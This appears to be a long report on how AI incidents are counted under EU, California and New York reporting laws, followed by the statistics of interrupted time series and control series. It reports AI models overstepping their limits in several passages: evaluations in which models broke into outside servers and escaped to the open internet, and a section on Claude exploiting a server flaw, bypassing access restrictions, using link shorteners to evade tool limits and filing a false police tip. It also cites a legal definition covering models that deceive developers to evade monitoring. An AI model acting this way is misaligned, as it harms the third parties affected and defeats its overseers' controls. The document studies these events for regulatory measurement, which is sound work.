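Hennis suggests that a company would report even when it may not have to because the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, while the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. British firms over-reported in 2018 for similar reasons. Because the reports come from a few large developers instead of thousands of organisations, one company's change of policy could double the total.

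The AI Office does not appear to know how many incidents there have been, though a reporting system is supposed to produce that number. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, describes how the office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information about the summer's break-ins at outside organisations. In November, more than a year after the reporting duty began, the Commission was still asking questions, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

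Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these events. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which a model breaks into another company's servers. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in. If Bastians and Herbosch are right, it belongs in the European record even though it fell below California's threshold.

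The Code also covers events below the reporting threshold. Hennis points out that it refers three times to *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, although the Act does not refer to them at all. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify and reassess risks, but they do not have to report them individually. If companies keep good records of near misses, the most informative data on frontier AI incidents may be in files that no official count uses.

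### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of *frontier models*, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report any *critical safety incident*. The term covers four kinds of incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

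Three of the four branches of the definition require that someone be hurt or that the loss be enormous. Only deception can qualify without either, and then the developer has to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. A count built on this definition will be very small in most years and could well be zero, even if there were many break-ins of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026.

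Under the section on reporting, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police. The report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Because reports include the incident date, the office could in principle count incidents by when they happened as well as by when they were reported. Outsiders probably won't see either count in any detail.

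The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year for the legislature and the governor. It must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. No count of SB 53 reports appears to be public yet. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which developers and the public file reports, does not give one.

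Readers of the first summary will need to check what it counts, because the law requires information about incidents that the office has *reviewed* since the previous summary. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those that members of the public submit through the same portal. Assigning more staff to read public tips could therefore raise the count. The office may also designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute, even one that doesn't require reports to California. If a suitable federal rule appeared and developers switched to it, California's count could suddenly fall to zero even though developers were reporting as reliably as before.

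New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition of an incident, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" where this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only with amendments that brought the law close to California's, and its definition is now nearly identical to the one in SB 53. The main difference for reporting is the deadline, which the governor's office describes as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days after discovery in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a report every year.

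Once the Illinois law also applies, a developer may have to report the same qualifying incident to three states, and adding the states' totals would count it three times.

### A hard case: Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, provides real events for testing how much these differences matter. It describes actions that Claude models should not have taken on real websites. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called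 the real-world impact minimal.

Fortune reported on one of the cases that month. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Article 73 would not have required a report. The duty applied to no one in October 2026, and a general-purpose model that browses the web during an evaluation is not obviously a high-risk system. The report would also have to go to a member state where the incident occurred, and the agencies Anthropic mentions are American.

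Article 55 is a closer case. Anthropic can't simply rely on the exclusion for testing before release, at least for Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale. But the Act requires a serious outcome, and by Anthropic's account there was none. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is the sort of act the Code's five-day category is meant to cover, if the breach is serious. Anthropic judged these actions significantly less severe than the four break-ins it had disclosed earlier, though a regulator might disagree after seeing the logs. A duty to report seems unlikely on the public facts, but a cautious company might file anyway, as OpenAI did over the wiki.

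Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception branch of SB 53 could apply. Claude's use of link shorteners comes nearest to it, since the model got around a limit that its developer's tool imposed. But that falls far short of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and people could argue about whether a shortened link is a deceptive technique. SB 53 also requires reports only about frontier models and encourages them about smaller ones, and it is not publicly known whether Haiku 4.5 crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations. The result would be the same under the RAISE Act from January 2027. The question would have been much harder under the wider definition in the original New York bill, because a false murder tip that no user asked for is plainly autonomous behaviour.

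So a disclosure that led Anthropic to brief the White House would probably have added nothing to any of the four official counts. That isn't necessarily a fault in the laws, since lawmakers wanted reports of disasters, not of every instance of misbehaviour in a browser session. But the official counts will barely change if this kind of behaviour becomes more or less common.

If one of the actions had been serious enough to report, the reporting periods would have started at different times. Suppose a model acts on 1 July. On 1 September the company searches its logs and finds the event and the model's part in it, and on 10 September its lawyers decide that the event meets the legal definition.

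| Duty | What starts the clock | Latest date for the first report | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | 6 September | 67 |
| RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 13 September | 74 |
| Article 73, general limit | Awareness of the incident | 16 September | 77 |
| SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 16 September | 77 |

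A company could argue that it "discovers" a critical safety incident under SB 53 only once it knows that the event is critical, which would move the last date to 25 September. New York's limit is shorter, but in this example it brings the report forward by only three days, because the lawyers have already taken nine. Every report in the table is on time, even though it arrives more than two months after the event, because no deadline starts running before the discovery.

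A company's findings depend on what it looks for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts that found nothing as serious as the four break-ins the company already knew of. A first automated pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The disclosure about the websites followed a month later. The two statements are consistent, because the October cases were milder, but they give very different impressions of how often Claude does something it shouldn't on a real system.

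All four break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and a single configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A regulator might log them as four incidents or as one. The choice makes a considerable difference to the statistics, because most simple methods treat incidents as independent and these four shared a cause.

### The records that already exist

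Two public collections come closest to a history of AI incidents from before the duties. Both depend mainly on the news.

The AI Incident Database went online in late 2020 and also contains incidents from decades earlier. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or other public account, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This definition is far wider than the legal ones and could include a false tip to the police, a deepfake advertisement or a delivery robot that almost hits a pedestrian. The database is narrower in one respect, because it holds only public incidents.

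Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, publishes annual totals from the database. It reported 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Such comparisons can mislead because a year's total can grow after it is first published. The 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023, but the next edition described the 233 incidents of 2024 as an increase of 56.4% over 2023, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to about 149. Presumably contributors had kept adding older incidents. Comparing the totals as first published would give a rise of 89% from 2023 to 2024 instead of 56%.

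The editors' rules have changed too. As generative AI spread, the editors began to treat some submissions as *variants*, meaning events with the same cause, the same kind of harm and the same AI system as an incident they had already recorded. They add a variant to the original incident instead of counting it as a new one. This is a reasonable way to avoid a separate entry for each time a chatbot invents a court case, but it also makes the incident count less sensitive to the harms that have become common. A tenfold increase in one familiar failure might barely change the count. The count also depends on how many editors there are and how much time they have, because a person has to read each submission.

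The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically collects news stories from a large international feed. It opened in November 2023, with data going back to 2014. Software groups stories about the same event and classifies them by whether AI caused harm. The OECD now separates *incidents*, in which harm occurred, from *hazards*, in which it could have, and has added "Hazards" to the monitor's name. By early 2026 the monitor was recording several hundred incidents a month, so one or two months of its records contained as many incidents as the AI Incident Database listed for all of 2025.

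Neither figure is clearly right or wrong. The software reads far more than a small team of editors could, but it also splits or misjudges events that a careful editor would merge or reject. The monitor is weak as a historical record because its classification can change all at once. If the OECD replaces the language model that sorts the stories and applies the new one only to fresh news, the series shifts abruptly on that date. If it reruns the new model over the whole archive, the shift disappears, but the figures published last year no longer match those published this year for the same period. Researchers who use the monitor across several years should save dated copies.

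The Commission's draft guidance for Article 73 seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible, which may eventually make the categories comparable. Alignment can't make the counts comparable, because the Commission's count depends on providers noticing and reporting faults, while the OECD's depends on journalists finding stories.

AI companies are moving toward more disclosure just before the new duties begin. Anthropic presents its October disclosure as part of an effort to publish standalone reports on its models' behavior more often, in addition to its regular risk reports and the documents it issues with each new model. OpenAI has also promised to disclose more. These publications give journalists material, some of which ends up in both collections. If the collections' totals rise in 2026 and 2027, the years researchers would most like to use as a baseline, part of the rise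 will come from companies disclosing more.

### Why the official series has no "before"

Suppose the Commission receives 40 serious-incident reports about stand-alone systems in the first twelve months after December 2027 and publishes the number. There will be no official figure for the year before. Counting that year as zero and reporting an increase of 40 would be wrong, because systems for recruitment, border control and exam grading were already in use and surely failed sometimes.

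The obvious substitute is a news-based collection. If a researcher searched the AI Incident Database for 2027 and found eight European cases that would have met the Article 73 definition, going from eight to 40 would look like a fivefold rise. But the two counts measure different things. The database contains cases that journalists heard about, while the 40 are cases that providers recognised they were legally obliged to report. The database also includes old systems, most of which the law exempts until their providers redesign them. The Article 73 count leaves out deaths from AI in medical devices, which newspapers would have covered.

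The British privacy regulator was in a better position in 2018 because health bodies and a few other groups reported both before and after that year's change. California has a similar advantage with automated vehicles, whose operators reported crashes under earlier rules. There is no such group of earlier reporters for frontier models or recruitment software.

Waiting does not fully solve the problem. By 2030 the Commission will have two or three years of Article 73 reports to compare, but during those years coverage of older systems will grow and providers will still be learning the rules. Even the start of the Article 55 duty is hard to date. The obligation dates from August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce it from August 2026. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July 2026 also led to a burst of searches and public disclosures by several developers. An analyst could reasonably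 choose any of these three dates as the point when reporting changed.

Companies' own logs still hold at least some of the missing record of earlier incidents. Anthropic could find its January break-in in August only because it had kept the transcripts. A provider that keeps its logs from 2027 could search them in 2028 using the legal definition then in force, and so produce an earlier figure comparable with the official one. The reporting duties will not require providers to keep logs from before the duties apply. The section on estimating AI incident rates covers what companies and regulators would need to record in the meantime.

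## Interrupted time series when the measurement changes

Unlike the new AI authorities, Britain's privacy regulator had counts from before its reporting duty began. The standard way to use such counts is an *interrupted time series*. An analyst fits a trend to the months before a known date, extends it past that date, and compares the extension with the actual figures. Statisticians call the extension the *counterfactual* because it represents what would have happened without the change.

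The method is usually used to measure a real change, as in a study of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) analysed 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies, and found about 11% fewer after the ban than expected from the earlier trend. They treat the difference as a real improvement in health, which makes sense only if hospitals recorded these cases the same way throughout. They note that hospitals may not have, because a new blood test for heart damage had been spreading through Italy since 2000. They also warn that a change in recording can bias the result if it coincides with the intervention.

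A reporting duty is such a change in recording. The same equation still works, but the analyst has to reverse the assumption and treat the true rate as steady on the start date, so that the jump in the count measures how much the recording changed.

### The segmented model

For counts, a common form of the model is:

**log E[Y_t] = log(exposure_t) + b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T)·D_t**

Suppose people use an automated system for 4 million hours every month, and a reporting duty starts in month 24.

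| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y_t] | Average number of reports to expect in month t | 16 in month 0 |
| exposure_t | Amount of use in month t | 4 million hours |
| b0 | Log of the reports per unit of exposure in month 0 | log 4, or four reports per million hours |
| b1 | Monthly growth of that rate before the duty | 0.0093, or about 0.9% a month |
| T | Month in which the duty starts | 24 |
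| D_t | 0 before month T, and 1 from then on | 0 up to month 23 |
| b2 | Log of the jump in month T | log 2.5, or 0.916 |
| b3 | Change in monthly growth from month T | −0.02, so reports then fall by about 1% a month |

Without the duty, the model predicts 20 reports in month 24, because monthly growth of 0.9% turns 16 into 20 over 24 months. With the duty, it predicts 50. Adding b2 to the logarithm of expected reports multiplies expected reports by exp(b2), the number whose logarithm is b2, so exp(b2) is 50 divided by 20, or 2.5. The exposure term is an *offset*, a term with no coefficient of its own, so expected reports double when use doubles.

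The last term uses (t − T) rather than t because (t − T) is zero in month T, which makes b2 exactly the jump on the start date. Lopez Bernal and colleagues multiply D_t by t instead. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* that both versions fit the same lines to the data. But with plain t, the coefficient on D_t measures the gap between the two lines at month 0, long before the duty existed. In the example it would be 1.396, and reading it as the jump would give a fourfold increase instead of a 2.5-fold one.

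Some researchers make this mistake. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of medicine use. Of the 60 that stated their model and interpreted its coefficients, 15 misinterpreted this one.

### From the jump to the capture ratio

Taking logarithms of the basic equation gives:

**log E[Y_t] = log(exposure_t) + log(true rate) + log(capture probability)**

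The model accounts for exposure separately, so b2 is the jump in the log of the true rate plus the jump in the log of the capture probability. If the true rate doesn't jump at T, the first term is zero and exp(b2) estimates the capture ratio.

The slope term b3 can't be split in the same way. Even if the true incident rate doesn't jump at T, it can start to fall faster afterwards, and so can the willingness to report. The method therefore estimates the capture ratio only at the start date. It can't distinguish between fewer incidents and declining compliance as the cause of a decline in counts over the next four years.

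National statistics offices face a similar problem when they redesign a survey. From 2005 Statistics Netherlands asked people about contact with neighbours and the sorting of chemical waste by telephone instead of in their homes, and the answers shifted abruptly. Van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, estimated how much of the shift came from the redesign by adding a term like b2·D_t to a model of the trend. They took the approach from earlier work on how a seat-belt law had affected British road casualties. The data alone don't determine whether the term represents a real change, as in the seat-belt work, or a change in measurement, as in the Dutch survey.

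Van den Brakel and Roels would have preferred a *parallel run*, in which the old and new surveys run side by side for a while, but it did not fit the budget. The United States redesigned its National Health Interview Survey in 1997 without one, and afterwards childhood asthma appeared to have become less common. A reporting law rarely allows a parallel run either, because it usually applies to everyone from the same day.

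### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the inference looks like this:

1. The true rate does not jump at T.
2. The exposure figures are correct, or wrong by the same proportion before and after T.
3. The same kinds of event belong in the count before and after T.
4. The trend from before T would have continued across it.
5. Therefore exp(b2) is the capture ratio.

**No real change happens at the same time.** This premise allows incidents to become more or less common throughout the period, as long as the change is gradual. But reporting duties seldom take effect without other changes. The GDPR introduced security requirements along with breach reporting, and lawmakers often act just after something has gone badly wrong, when companies are already changing their behaviour. Van den Brakel and Roels state that if a real change coincides exactly with the redesign, the model wrongly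 counts it as an effect of the redesign.

The capture ratio is the factor by which reports rose divided by the factor by which incidents rose, so the error from assuming that incidents stayed constant is easy to calculate. In the example, the trend predicts 20 reports and 50 arrive, which gives a capture ratio of 2.5 if true incidents did not change. If they rose by 25% that month, the ratio is 2. If they fell by 20%, it is about 3.1. If they rose by 150%, it is 1, meaning that reporting did not improve. A second series that the duty does not affect can help narrow these possibilities, as the section on control series explains.

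**Exposure is known.** Errors in measured exposure cause trouble when they change at T. If a company's figures for hours of use are always 30% too low, b0 absorbs the error and b2 stays the same. But suppose a developer releases a popular model in the month the law starts, and an analyst who has only a yearly total for use spreads it evenly over twelve months. The sudden growth in use will then look like better reporting.

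European medicines regulators ran into this problem when they used interrupted time series to study reporting itself. The EU puts a black triangle on certain medicines to encourage doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, compared reports for 11 active substances in the 12 months before and after regulators added them to the list of these medicines. They had to estimate the number of patients mostly from manufacturers' periodic reports, each covering between six months and several years, and they smoothed the figures between reports. For some products they used consumption data from six countries with about 30% of the EU's population. Segec and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can distort important trends. A smoothed series also can't show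 a sudden change in use.

The offset also assumes that incidents grow in proportion to use, which may not be true for some kinds of incident. A near-collision involves two aircraft, for example, so doubling the number of flights in the same airspace could more than double the number of near-collisions.

Reading exp(b2) as a ratio of capture probabilities assumes that the definition of an incident stays fixed, and a new law rarely copies the old definition. If 10 of the 50 reports describe events that the previous rules did not cover, only 40 are comparable with the predicted 20, and the capture ratio falls from 2.5 to 2. If five of those 40 are second reports of the same incident, it falls to 1.75. An analyst with access to the reports can correct much of this error by applying the old definition to the new reports and removing duplicates. An analyst who has only the published total can't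 do this and should describe exp(b2) as a ratio of counts, not of capture probabilities.

The model assumes that reports grow at a constant percentage rate before T and extends that growth past T. British breach reports show how much the estimate can depend on this assumption. They grew by 17%, to 957, in the first quarter of 2018. An analyst who leaves out the next quarter, when the GDPR began, and projects no further growth would predict 957 reports for July to September. The actual count was 4,056, which is 4.2 times as many. Projecting 17% growth per quarter raises the prediction to about 1,320 and lowers the ratio to 3.1. But if early compliance with the GDPR caused the 17% growth, this projection counts part of the law's effect as background growth.

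Two quarters are too few, because a line always fits two points perfectly and so there is no way to tell how wrong it might be. With a longer series, the analyst can partly check this premise by hiding the last year before the duty, fitting the model to the earlier data, and seeing how well it predicts the hidden months. But very old data may be misleading, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against a longer series where the historical trend has changed substantially.

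The premise that the true rate is continuous is the hardest of the four to defend with the counts alone. Someone could check the other three, at least in part, by looking up records.

### Rescaling the earlier series

An analyst who accepts the estimated break can use it to make the counts before and after the change comparable. Van den Brakel and Roels do this for surveys by either adding the break to the values before the redesign or subtracting it from the values after it. When the model uses the logarithm of the count, adding b2 is the same as multiplying the count by exp(b2). Doing this to every count before T estimates what the regulator would have received if the duty had already applied.

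The rescaled figures have to reflect the uncertainty in b2. If the estimate of b2 is 0.916 with a standard error of 0.2, the 95% interval for the capture ratio runs from 1.69 to 3.70. The table applies this interval to an earlier year with 240 reports and compares the result with a later year with 540.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture ratio | 1.69 | 2.5 | 3.70 |
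| Earlier year, rescaled | 406 | 600 | 888 |
| Change to the later year | 33% rise | 10% fall | 39% fall |

A chart with only the central estimate would show a modest improvement in safety. The data are equally compatible with a substantial deterioration. (The interval is still a little too narrow, because the 240 and the 540 also vary by chance.)

All the rescaled years share the same error. If one earlier year had 200 reports and the next had 240, the second is 20% higher whatever the capture ratio is. Rescaling therefore adds uncertainty only to comparisons across the break. Separate error bars on each earlier year hide the fact that the error is shared. It is better to draw several thousand values of b2 from its estimated distribution, rescale the whole earlier series with each, and report the resulting range for the comparison of interest.

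The standard error also excludes uncertainty about the premises. If the number of incidents could have fallen by up to 20% or risen by up to 25% in month T, the range for the capture ratio widens from 1.69–3.70 to about 1.35–4.6. A Bayesian analysis can include this uncertainty as probabilities, as shown in the section on estimating AI incident rates.

Rescaling has two limits that more data can't remove. First, the rescaled series can't provide evidence that safety stayed the same when the law began, because the method calculates the ratio by assuming that it did. Second, a single ratio may be badly wrong for particular kinds of incident. Companies probably reported most deaths even when they did not have to, so the capture ratio for deaths may be close to 1. If so, multiplying the earlier death count by 2.5 would greatly overstate the number of deaths.

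### Gradual starts, clusters and uncertain dates

The variable D_t switches from 0 to 1 overnight, but reporters seldom change their behavior that quickly. If the capture probability rises over six months, the model will underestimate the jump, and much of the rise will appear in b3 as a trend.

One remedy is to leave out the phase-in period. Another, mentioned by Wang and colleagues, is to use a *penetration variable*, which measures how far a change has spread. D_t would then rise from 0 to 1 in steps as more companies set up their reporting systems. Both remedies weaken the argument for continuity. An analyst who skips six months has to assume that the true rate stayed on its trend for that long, which is much harder to believe than that it didn't jump overnight.

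Segec and colleagues expected reports to jump as soon as a medicine joined the list, but found no immediate jump for any of the 11 substances. For two of them, reports grew gradually, by 10% and 13% a month relative to the earlier trend. Growth of 13% a month compounds to more than fourfold in a year, though they call the increases modest. The interval around that estimate is 4% to 22% a month, which equals a 1.6-fold to elevenfold rise over a year. A gradual effect is plausible because packages already in circulation did not carry the triangle, but a slow rise in real side effects would produce the same pattern.

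Incident reports also come in clusters, as they did after the Capita breaches, and a single news story can prompt reports for months. These patterns cause two separate problems for the error bars.

*Overdispersion* means that counts vary more than the simplest model, the Poisson distribution, allows. The Poisson distribution makes the variance equal to the mean, so if reports average 100 a month, the monthly count should usually fall between about 80 and 120. When counts vary more widely, a simple correction multiplies every standard error by the square root of the ratio of the observed variance to the Poisson variance. In monthly malaria cases from one district of Côte d'Ivoire, *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying (IRS) efficiently?* found a ratio of about 118, so uncorrected confidence intervals would have been about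 11 times too narrow. The paper ultimately uses the *negative binomial* distribution, which has an extra parameter for such variation.

*Autocorrelation* means that neighbouring months resemble each other more than distant ones do, even after the model has allowed for the trend. Each new month therefore adds less information than an independent one would. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.5, then 24 months give roughly as much information as eight independent ones when estimating an average. The usual count models don't account for this, and Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) warn in *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series* that this can produce too many false positives.

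A popular way to handle autocorrelation, adding the log of last month's count to the equation, can distort the estimate of the capture ratio. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2019) use it in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* and note that it makes the other coefficients difficult to interpret. Here b2 would measure only the immediate part of the jump, because the higher count in month T raises the prediction for the next month, and so on. If the coefficient on last month's count is 0.4 and b2 is 0.55, the immediate ratio is 1.7, but the count eventually settles at about 2.5 times its earlier level. To preserve the meaning of exp(b2), an analyst can leave the equation unchanged and widen the intervals instead, as in the Newey–West method. Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023) compare that method with two others in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*.

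Sometimes the date of the break is unclear, as with the three possible dates for the AI Act's duty on general-purpose models. If analysts use the data to choose the date, an ordinary significance test produces false alarms more often than its stated rate. With 24 candidate months and a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71% if the tests were independent. The tests overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

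Some programs account for the search for a date. Segec and colleagues used one called Joinpoint, which looks for changes in trend without being given a date, and its results mostly agreed with those from the fixed-date analysis. When only a few dates are plausible, it is simpler to name them before seeing the counts, fit the model at each, and publish all the results.

### When there are few reports

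Suppose a regulator receives three reports in the year before a reporting duty takes effect and nine in the year after, with equal exposure. If nothing had changed, each of the 12 reports would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

The same reasoning gives an exact interval for the ratio. If the expected number of reports is R times as high after the duty begins, each report has probability R/(1 + R) of falling in the later year. Nine out of 12 is compatible with a probability between about 43% and 94.5%, and so with a ratio from about 0.75 (a decrease) to about 17. With 30 reports before and 90 after, the count would still triple, but the interval would narrow to between about 2 and 4.7.

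The interval for the counts of three and nine includes both no change and a tenfold improvement in reporting, so we can't conclude that the duty had no effect. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes independent reports and no underlying trend.

Estimating a trend as well takes far more data. Liu and colleagues simulated series with a known change and counted how often a standard test detected it. For a combined change in level and slope of 0.5 on the log scale (a 65% jump if it were all in the level), the test detected the change 12% of the time with 24 time points, 52% with 48, and 76% with 56. These figures are for a Poisson series without autocorrelation, split equally before and after the change. They would differ with larger or smaller counts, but a test on two years of monthly data will often miss a change that matters.

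Analysts often drop small series. Segec and colleagues began with 79 substances that had a year of earlier data and excluded 68 because they had too few reports. Their findings describe medicines with many reports, so reporting on a new or rarely used product could respond quite differently.

AI incident counts may stay in the excluded range for years. California will publish a summary only once a year, and *The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that a slope takes at least two points on each side of a break. Combining several years or several kinds of incident gives larger counts but mixes incidents with different capture ratios.

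### A test on European aviation

Regulation 376/2014, the EU's law on reporting aviation safety events, has applied since 15 November 2015. It covers *occurrences*, meaning events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could if nobody dealt with them. This is a much wider category than accidents. National authorities send the reports to a shared database, the European Central Repository.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) used an interrupted time series to assess the law. Consultants fitted models to data from 2009 to 2015 and projected them to 2019, with air traffic as one of the background variables. The projected number of reports grew modestly as traffic increased. The actual number grew faster, from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, and the Commission concluded that the Regulation had helped to increase reporting. The main text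 charts the comparison, and Annex 9 of the consultants' technical annexes contains the analysis.

The conclusion may well be right, but the yearly totals alone give it little support. The Regulation applied for less than seven weeks of 2015, so nearly all of that year falls before the change. Reports grew by about 10% a year from 2015 to 2019, so the size of the effect depends on how fast they would have grown without the Regulation.

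| Assumed yearly growth without the Regulation | Projected reports in 2019 | Actual reports divided by projected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200,000 | 1.46 |
| 3% | 225,000 | 1.29 |
| 6% | 252,000 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 293,000 | 1.00 |

None of these ratios is exp(b2), because four years of changing slopes have had time to add to any jump in November 2015.

The earlier record is a poor guide to expected growth because countries were still joining the database. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014* gives the average number of reports that entered it each day: 6.6 in 2003, 21.4 in 2004, 127 in 2007 and 407 in 2012. By 2012 all member states had been contributing for almost a year. A trend that starts in 2009 therefore includes growth from countries joining, which is little evidence of how often pilots or mechanics reported anything. Growth stopped after 2012, and the average for 2014 was 398 a day. An analyst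 could therefore project a steep rise from data starting in 2009 but almost none from data starting in 2012.

The count for the year before the Regulation is uncertain too. At 398 a day, the database received about 145,000 reports in 2014. If that figure is comparable with the 200,000 for 2015, reports rose by more than a third before the Regulation had much time to take effect. Organisations may have started to comply early, since the EU had adopted the law in April 2014. But the figures may not be comparable. EASA put the total number of reports in the database at the end of 2014 at 953,633, while the Commission's evaluation puts it at 1,125,264. The difference of 171,631 is larger than the 145,000 reports estimated for all of 2014.

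A likely explanation is that countries went on uploading older reports after EASA had counted. If so, recent years always look too low at first, and the rise from 2014 to 2015 may be partly or wholly an artefact. The Commission's later figures have a similar problem. Its cumulative total grew by 1,423,314 between the end of 2014 and 2019. Subtracting the yearly figures for 2015 and 2019 leaves an average of about 310,000 a year for 2016 to 2018, more than in 2019. Either reporting peaked and then declined, or the two sets of figures measure different things. The Commission's chart of the database is dated 31 December 2019, before some of that December's reports could have arrived.

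The definition changed as well. Airlines and others already had to report certain events under Directive 2003/42/EC, which required each member state to run a compulsory scheme. The Regulation had a broader scope, set common standards, and gave more protection to people who report. Even a perfect estimate of the jump would therefore compare a stronger duty with a weaker one. It would be little help in predicting what happens when an industry gets its first duty, as AI developers are now. People the Commission consulted thought the effect was greatest in countries and parts of the industry without a mature reporting system, which suggests that a first duty might produce a larger jump.

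The database also mixes compulsory and voluntary reports. According to the evaluation, most member states do not distinguish between them, although its footnote for this claim refers to only 14 of 39 workshop participants. Some countries also fail to match duplicate reports. An increase could therefore come from better compliance with the reporting duty, more voluntary reports of minor events, or the same event appearing twice, and readers can't separate these causes using the totals.

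The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) makes the usual assumption about accidents, that the measurement stayed the same and the actual rate changed. This is more reasonable for accidents, because a crashed aircraft is hard to overlook, than for serious incidents, whose rate peaked in 2016 because of changes in classification. In the document, the accident rate falls from 3.5 per million flights before the Regulation to 1.3 after it, while the projection without the Regulation stays flat. Yet the same document describes the rate as falling continuously since 2014, a year before the Regulation applied. A projection that continued that fall would attribute less of the decline to the Regulation. The Commission concedes that it could not predict with certainty what would have happened otherwise, and that isolating the effect of reporting from the rest of aviation safety would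 be extremely difficult.

If the Regulation made flying safer, there should have been fewer occurrences to report, so the growth in reports understates the improvement in reporting. The accident rate fell by 63%. If occurrences per flight fell as steeply, the factor by which the capture probability rose would be about 2.7 times the factor by which reports per flight rose. Occurrences per flight probably fell by much less, since most occurrences are minor and have different causes from accidents. But calculating a capture ratio for European aviation requires knowing how much they fell, which the reports don't show.

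## Control series: telling more reports from more incidents

The European aviation reports don't show how much the number of incidents really changed, but a second set of figures can sometimes indicate this. A *control series* is a comparable series whose measurement did not change at the date in question. If incidents in the two series rise and fall together, growth in the control is the real growth, and any extra growth in the affected series comes from more complete reporting.

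### The calculation

**capture ratio = growth factor of the affected series ÷ growth factor of the control series**

A growth factor is the later count divided by the earlier one. Suppose reports under a new duty rise from 100 to 300 while a control series rises from 40 to 60. The growth factors are 3 and 1.5, so the estimated capture ratio is 3 divided by 1.5, or 2. By this estimate, there were 1.5 times as many incidents, and each was twice as likely to be counted.

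The division isolates the change in capture because the affected series grew through both incidents and capture, while the control grew only through incidents. Exposure and the true rate can each change by any amount, as long as their product grows by the same factor in both series. The true rate can jump at the start date if both series share the jump, which a single-series projection does not allow. Economists call the method *difference-in-differences* because, on a logarithmic scale, it subtracts one change from another.

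With health bodies as a rough control, the capture ratio for the British breach reports of 2018 is about 3.2 (5.6 divided by 1.8). If the GDPR also made health bodies report more, the real ratio was higher.

Errors in the assumptions bias the estimate proportionally. If capture in the control also rose by 20%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2. If incidents in the affected series grew by 20% more than those in the control, it is too high by the same factor.

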